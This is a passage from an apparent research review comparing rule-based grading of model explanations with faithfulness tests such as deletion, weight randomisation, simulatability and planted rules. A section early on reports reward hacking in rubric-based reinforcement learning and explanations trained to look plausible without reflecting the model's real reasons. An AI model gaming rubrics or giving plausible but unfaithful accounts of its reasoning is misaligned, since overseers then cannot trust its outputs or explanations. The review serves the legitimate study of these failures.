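With the smaller reward model, training on the text alone did not increase unfaithful explanations on the pronoun task (13.2%), so the harm depends on which explanations the reward model scores highly. The remedy is promising because it uses the result of running the model again, which a grader of text alone does not have. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) raises a related objection, that training with an outside judge of whether a rationale supports the correct answer puts plausibility ahead of the model's real reasons.

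Rubrics have also become common training targets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions, rewarding it by the weighted share of rubric items it satisfied. A panel of three stronger models checked the grades but did not influence the training. The study graded answers rather than explanations of a model's output, but the same incentives would apply to explanations.

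With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly earned credit at the start and 65% by the end. With a stronger grader, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made similar mistakes. About a third came from crediting an answer that met only part of a requirement, which is like passing an explanation of "bed to toilet" that mentions only the bed.

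The rubric was incomplete, so a better grader didn't solve the problem. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts. The same kind of judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts when they didn't have the rubric. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

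Rules about expected evidence have the same imbalance, since they reward an explanation for citing the shower but don't penalise it for misdescribing the model. A model trained on them could learn to cite the shower every time. Zhu and colleagues' overreach rubric has the opposite imbalance, so a model trained on it would probably learn to say as little as possible.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly omitting some rubric items at each training step, so that a model gains less from tricks such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that gives graders known biases to study how models learn to exploit them. Both seem useful against careless grading, but neither would stop a model from learning the lookup table, because an explanation that names the shower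 satisfies the "bathing" rule as written, however carefully the grader applies it.

### When a sensible explanation is enough

The objection is much weaker if we already know which inputs the model can use. If a "bathing" detector receives data only from bathroom sensors, an explanation might still cite the wrong bathroom sensor, but the detector can't be relying on a shortcut elsewhere in the home, such as a closet sensor.

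Some readers also don't need an account of the model. A technician who reads that an idle chiller's oil heater may be drawing power can check the heater. The suggestion is useful if it is right, however the model arrived at it, and experts' plausibility ratings are a reasonable way to choose between such suggestions. But this works only if the reader checks, and the results from Lukassen and colleagues suggest that a fluent explanation can make a reader less suspicious.

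Stated reasons can also carry information about a model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests whether a model's explanations help other models predict what it will do. Only about 7% of explanations from leading models led all the predictors to the wrong answer, compared with about 15% for two small models. Not misleading every predictor is a fairly low bar, but explanations that were only plausible stories could easily fail to meet it more often.

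The best argument for rule-based grading is that a failing grade can expose a shortcut. LIME's explanation of the "Atheism" post did this by citing "Posting" and "Host", words from the email headers. But this only works if the explainer can produce explanations that fail. The lookup table would have cited religious vocabulary and passed, and nobody would have learned that the model was using the headers. It therefore makes sense to read the failed explanations before comparing pass rates, and to investigate what the model was doing before discarding the explainer that produced them.

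## Comparing rule-based grades with tests of faithfulness

Tests of faithfulness change the input or the model and then rerun the model, which rule-based grading does not do. The results can therefore contradict an explanation that satisfies the rules.

### Deleting the cited evidence, or keeping only that evidence

Two widely used tests come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models that highlight the words behind their predictions. Let s(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted label on input x, and let R be the features that the explanation cites.

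Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

To measure comprehensiveness, the tester deletes the cited features and runs the model again. A large drop in the prediction's probability suggests that the model depended on those features, so a higher score is better. To measure sufficiency, the tester deletes everything except the cited features. If they are enough to support the prediction, the probability barely falls, so a lower score is better.

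In a hypothetical example, a classifier gives "cook" a probability of 0.90 for a half-hour period. Explanation A cites a kitchen motion sensor, which is on the list of expected evidence for "cook". Explanation B cites a thermostat, which isn't.

| | A: kitchen motion sensor | B: thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based grade | Pass | Fail |
| Probability after deleting it | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.02 | 0.55 |
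| Probability after keeping only it | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Sufficiency | 0.70 | 0.15 |

A passes the rules and B fails, but B does much better on both tests of faithfulness.

A's result doesn't prove that the classifier ignores movement in the kitchen. Several motion sensors there may fire together, so if the tester deletes only one, the others still carry the same information. The tester should delete all of them at once. If the probability then drops sharply, A was right about the kitchen but too specific about the sensor.

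Duplicated evidence can also make the two tests disagree. The earlier classifier outputs "bathing" if either the shower sensor or the sink sensor fires. When both have fired, an explanation that cites only the shower scores 0 on both tests, which is the worst result for comprehensiveness and the best for sufficiency. If the classifier instead required both sensors, the same explanation would score 1 on both, which is the best result for comprehensiveness and the worst for sufficiency.

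### Four combinations of results

| Rule-based grade | Effect of deletion | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Large drop | The model used sensible evidence | Accept the explanation for this input |
| Pass | Little change (A) | The explanation is unfaithful, or other features duplicate the evidence | Delete the related features together; if little changes, don't present it as the model's reason |
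| Fail | Large drop (B) | The rule set has a gap, or the model uses a shortcut | Keep the explanation and find out which |
| Fail | Little change | The explainer has probably misread the model | Check for duplicated evidence, then try another explainer |

The right response to B depends on where the thermostat is. If it is near the stove, the rule writer should add the thermostat to the list. If it is in the bathroom, the classifier has probably learned a quirk of this home, and its developer should fix that before using the classifier in other homes.

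Explanations like A are the most dangerous because they look right, so nobody has a reason to investigate them. Testers who examine only the failures will never find them, so they should also run the deletion test on some randomly chosen passes.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose 60% of a system's explanations are faithful and, as in the earlier example, 90% of the faithful ones and 80% of the unfaithful ones pass the rules. Out of 1,000 explanations, 600 are faithful, of which 540 pass. The other 400 are unfaithful, of which 320 pass. The probability that a passing explanation is faithful is therefore

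540 / (540 + 320) = 0.63.

So a pass raises the probability that an explanation is faithful only from 60% to 63%. A fail changes it more, lowering it to 60 / (60 + 80), or 43%, but only 14% of explanations fail. The table shows how these results change with the pass rates, still assuming that 60% of explanations are faithful.

| Faithful ones that pass | Unfaithful ones that pass | Faithful, given a pass | Faithful, given a fail |
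|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 63% | 43% |
| 90% | 40% | 77% | 20% |
| 90% | 10% | 93% | 14% |
| 50% | 80% | 48% | 79% |

The last row could describe a model that often relies on shortcuts. Accurate explanations of such a model often fail the domain rules, so a pass is evidence against faithfulness.

A tester can estimate the pass rates by grading a few hundred explanations with the rules and running a deletion test on the same explanations. This requires a cutoff for "faithful". One reasonable choice is to count an explanation as faithful if deleting the features it cites lowers the probability more than deleting the same number of random features. Any mistakes in the deletion test will affect the estimates, but using them is much better than assuming that a pass is evidence of faithfulness.

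### Randomising the model's weights

Another test examines the explanation method instead of a single explanation. The tester explains some predictions, replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, and explains the same labels on the same inputs again. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* cites a 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues for the principle that a method explains nothing about the model if its output doesn't change.

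The label-only lookup table would fail this test, even though it passes every rule. But the test is easy to pass, since even an explainer that cites random sensors would give different explanations after the weights changed.

Randomisation is more useful when combined with a rule set. SHAP passed 92% of the time in the Milan home. If it still passed 85% of the time for the same labels after someone randomised the network's weights, most of its passes would not depend on what the network had learned. They might instead reflect which sensors tend to fire during each activity. The published paper does not report this check for the Milan network.

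### Predicting what the model will do next

**Simulatability** is how much an explanation helps a reader predict the model's behaviour. The reader first sees an input, the model's output and a changed input, and predicts the output for the changed input. The reader then predicts it again after seeing an explanation of the original output. The explanation's score is the resulting gain in accuracy. For example, someone who knows that a classifier relied on the closet sensor should be better at predicting its output when that sensor sends no signal.

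*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used this test to compare explanations from three small language models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Each of the 1,204 trials paired a question with another about the same passage. The language model GPT-5-mini acted as the reader. Hong and Roth then repeated the test for Llama 3, one of the three models, with DeepSeek-R1 as the reader. The gains below are in percentage points, and the last column shows how often the two readers made exactly the same prediction.

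| Explanation of Llama 3's answer | Gain, GPT-5-mini | Gain, DeepSeek-R1 | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 17.9 | 53% |
| Template quoting the most influential sentence | 16.9 | 3.9 | 29% |
| Template quoting that sentence and its top word | 8.9 | 3.9 | 36% |
| Reason given after the answer | 3.2 | 1.6 | 35% |
| Fluent rewrite of the influential evidence | 1.7 | 0.6 | 14% |
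| Template quoting only the top word | −0.3 | −0.1 | 32% |

The fluent rewrite helped much less than the clumsy template that quoted a sentence, so an explanation that reads better isn't necessarily more useful for prediction. Quoting the most influential sentence also helped more than quoting a random one, which gained only 4.5 points with GPT-5-mini. This suggests that the attribution method identified something relevant.

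It is less clear that the gains measure knowledge of the *model*. Hong and Roth describe the reader as seeing the original input, but their printed prompts leave out the passage, so an explanation that quotes it may simply give the reader the answer to the next question. This would explain why even random sentences helped, and why quoting three influential sentences instead of one raised the average gain across the three models from 13.8 to 16.9 points.

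Hong and Roth's transfer experiment supports this reading. Llama's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of Llama by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models by an average of 18.2 points. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, and a smaller part is specific to the model. A better version of the test would give the reader the passage both times.

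Low agreement between readers is another problem. They often disagreed even on whether the model would answer, matching in only 17% of cases for the fluent rewrites and 77% for step-by-step reasoning. Exact agreement is a strict standard for free text, and both readers ranked step-by-step reasoning first. But the large advantage of quoting a sentence alone over quoting a sentence and a word disappeared with DeepSeek-R1. A tester should use more than one reader before trusting any but the largest differences.

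Longer reasoning doesn't seem to make explanations much more predictive. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* varied the reasoning effort of two models and found a small upward trend for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none for GPT-5.2.

### Does plausibility track faithfulness?

Several studies have measured both properties on the same explanations or models. *ICE* (2026) makes the most direct comparison. It scored individual explanations on how much the highlighted words overlapped with those people had marked and on how faithful the highlights were, then correlated the two scores. Across three language models and two attribution methods, the correlation ranged from −0.018 to 0.033. Each correlation was based on 351 to 493 examples, enough to rule out anything but a weak relationship, so on this dataset at least, agreement with human reasons was almost useless as a guide to faithfulness.

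In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) studied what happens when developers train a model to have plausible explanations. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that matched the correct label up to 95% of the time. The outline of the clothing served as the expected evidence. Their main plausibility score was the share of the attribution that fell inside the outline, which closely resembles the Explanation Score's share of relevance on fitting states.

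Training the model to keep its explanations inside the outline raised plausibility by an average of up to 14 percentage points, but accuracy when the shortcut no longer matched the label rose by an average of at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures with the background removed improved accuracy more, by an average of up to 4.8 points, but improved plausibility less. The plausibility gains were weaker and less consistent for LIME and SHAP than for methods closely related to the one used in training. This is a sign that the model may not have changed what it uses, because a real change should show up in every good explainer.

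Faithfulness did not reliably rise or fall with plausibility or accuracy. Dembinsky and colleagues measured it by altering parts of each image in the order of importance given by the explanation and checking whether the model's output changed early. In one case with the corner square, training made the model more accurate without the shortcut, shifted its reliance towards the clothing, and made its explanations much more plausible, but faithfulness fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanations shifted towards the clothing more than the model's reliance did.

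Before this training, an explanation could be highly faithful because it pointed at the square, but it would fail a rule that requires explanations to point at clothing. The model was still making its decision for a bad reason, so a high faithfulness score does not show that the model is sound.

Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, scored six language models on two sets of medical questions. On questions about treating pain, Gemma had the highest plausibility, at 0.79, but a faithfulness of only 0.23. Llama 3 scored 0.76 for plausibility and 0.58 for faithfulness. On questions about biomedical research, Gemma had the highest scores on both measures, at 0.74 and 0.65. Calculated from the published scores, the rank correlation between plausibility and faithfulness was 0.49 on the first set and 0.83 on the second, but six models are too few to draw firm conclusions from either correlation.

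Plausibility scores need careful interpretation because they average correctness, which requires an expert's reference explanation, with consistency, which was above 0.96 for every model. Consistency therefore adds nearly half a point to every model's score, even when correctness is low. Gemma's correctness on the pain questions, for example, was only 0.59.

One part of the faithfulness score resembles a deletion test. The model lists five keywords as important to its answer, and the tester removes them and checks whether the model now responds that it lacks information. Gemma scored 0 on the pain questions. Meditron, a medical model, scored 0.589, but Shailya and colleagues say that it tends to answer "Unknown" by default. A model that often answers "Unknown" can therefore score well on this test whether or not it named the right keywords.

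Shailya and colleagues combine plausibility P and faithfulness F in a harmonic mean, 2PF / (P + F), which is 0.36 for Gemma on the pain questions. The combined score penalises a model that is strong on only one property, but it doesn't show which one. A model with Gemma's two scores swapped would also get 0.36, although it would need to improve on the other property. It is better to publish the two scores separately.

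### Checking a stated claim by running the model

Some explanations make claims that a tester can check by making the change they describe. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* checks such claims for a model that predicts whether someone with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. Clinics often lack expensive tests such as brain scans, so a useful report might include whether getting a missing test would change the prediction.

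The study used 307 people with complete records. It hid some of each person's test results and ran the model. For a sample of 40 people, it also had language models write reports. It then restored a hidden result and ran the model again. A claim that the test would matter counted as correct if the predicted probability moved by at least 0.10.

Three small language models were right 27% to 41% of the time with the three prompting methods that didn't check claims. Their accuracy rose to 69% when a checking program returned false claims to them for revision. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 99.9% with the same procedure.

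Across all the small models' claims, restoring the missing test changed the prediction only about 26% of the time. A program that always wrote "this test would not change the prediction" would have been right about 74% of the time, so the 69% result is no better than repeating that sentence. More importantly, the checking program had access to the hidden results. A clinic doesn't have the results of a scan nobody has taken, so the procedure can evaluate a reporting system but can't correct reports for real patients with missing tests.

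The study also found a problem that rule-based grading would not detect. Depending on how the system filled in missing test results, 12% to 23% of the total attribution went to tests whose results the model had never received. If a rule set listed a brain scan as expected evidence, an explanation could pass by citing a scan that the patient never had.

Even running the model doesn't help if the checking program misses the claims. In one sample of reports, an LLM judge found 8,615 claims about direction, such as whether a result raised the predicted risk. The program extracted 120 claims about direction or ranking from the same reports. In a separate set of 50 reports, a physician confirmed that 27 contained at least one wrong direction or false fact about the patient. The program had flagged none of the 27.

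### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

One cause is that deletion can create unnatural inputs. In a smart home, deleting a motion event is fairly safe because motion sensors are silent most of the time. But a thermostat always has a reading, so the tester has to choose a replacement, such as the average temperature. Sufficiency tests are riskier because they keep only the cited events, so almost nothing else happens in the home.

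*ICE* shows how much results can depend on what replaces the removed words. It compared deleting words with replacing them with retrieved text. The table gives the explanations' win rates. Rates between 50% and 55% count as near random, and rates below 50% count against faithfulness. "Inference" refers to a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model and task | Deletion | Retrieved text |
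|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, inference | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen, inference | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Qwen, sentiment | 68.4% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek, sentiment | 62.2% | 53.9% |

Llama's explanations look excellent under one procedure and worse than random under the other. When the procedures agree, as they do for Qwen on inference, *ICE* treats this as a sign of genuine faithfulness. A tester should try at least two replacements and be suspicious of any result that depends on which one is used.

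Tests can disagree even when the inputs are realistic. One test counts how many of the highest-ranked words a tester must remove before the model changes its decision. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the explanations that do best on this test may do worst on sufficiency.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* compares eight faithfulness criteria and argues that they often test different claims. "The model used the thermostat" might mean that the prediction depended on the thermostat, which comprehensiveness tests; that the thermostat was enough to support the prediction, which sufficiency tests; or that it contributed a certain amount to the score, which other criteria test.

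The paper's example concerns the reasons US lenders must give when they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Past missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley methods, such as SHAP, split the joint effect equally between the two factors that produce it.

| Factor | Shapley contribution | Reduction if corrected alone |
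|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the lender can give two reasons, the Shapley method selects missed payments and inquiries, but correcting one factor at a time would favour the other two. An applicant whose credit use was recorded wrongly would have no reason to check it after reading the Shapley explanation. But correcting one factor at a time isn't always better. If either of two factors were enough to trigger a penalty, correcting just one would change nothing, so this method would give neither any weight.

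I think the paper is right that a tester has to decide what an explanation claims before choosing a test.

An applicant looking for an error needs to know which single correction would matter, while a bank auditing its scoring model may care more about how much each factor contributed overall. Choosing the test before seeing any results stops developers from picking whichever one favours their own explainer.

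### Planting a rule that the model is known to use

One way around these disagreements is to build a model whose reasons are already known. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, did this with a spam filter for text messages. They changed or added training messages so that the labels mostly followed one of three rules:

- French messages are spam.
- Messages under 30 characters that contain a question mark are spam.
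- Messages with four digits in a row are not spam.

They left some messages that broke each rule, then checked that the filter had learned the rule. On test messages covered by the rules, accuracy was 83%, 85% and 92%, and the filter's confidence in the relabelled messages had shifted as expected.

The explainers in this study cite influential training messages instead of features. A good explanation of a French message should therefore cite other French messages. The table shows the share of supporting messages that followed the planted rule.

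| Explainer | French | Short question | Four digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Influence functions | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Datamodels | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| RelatIF | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| TraceIn | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

RelatIF does badly because it suppresses training examples that are hard for the model to fit, and messages affected by a planted rule are often hard to fit. A companion paper, *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024), also measured how closely the cited examples resembled the input. With ten examples per explanation, RelatIF scored highest on resemblance (0.68, against 0.52 for influence functions) but lowest on recovering the rules (0.3, against 0.82). People would probably find the closest examples the most sensible. The comparison is loose, though, because the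 resemblance scores come from images and the rule-recovery scores from text messages.

The same approach can calibrate a rule-based grade. Planting errors in explanations tests whether a grader notices them, whereas planting a rule in the training data tests whether the grade has anything to do with the model. For the smart home, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Edit the training records so that the closet sensor alone determines "bathing", and shuffle the bathroom sensors so that they carry no information about it.
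2. Train a classifier and confirm that it learned the rule. Silencing the closet sensor should remove the "bathing" output, and silencing the bathroom sensors should not.
3. Explain the classifier's "bathing" outputs with several methods, and count an explanation as faithful if it cites the closet and no bathroom sensor.
4. Grade every explanation with the rule set, and calculate the pass rates for faithful and unfaithful explanations separately.
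5. Repeat the process with a sensor that is on the list, such as the one in the shower.

The second step matters because accuracy alone can't show which signal the classifier used. Dembinsky and colleagues similarly tested their models on images that contained only the clothing or only the shortcut.

Under the published rules for the Milan home, every faithful explanation of the closet classifier would fail. For the shower classifier, explanations that cited the shower would pass, but so would those that wrongly cited another listed sensor. The pass rates from both experiments can be used directly to calculate how strongly a pass indicates faithfulness.

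These rates may not carry over to an ordinary classifier, because a planted signal is usually stronger and cleaner than the signals a model finds by itself. It would help to vary the strength of the planted signal. Dembinsky and colleagues used shortcuts that matched the label 50%, 80% and 95% of the time, and their models relied on these shortcuts to very different degrees.
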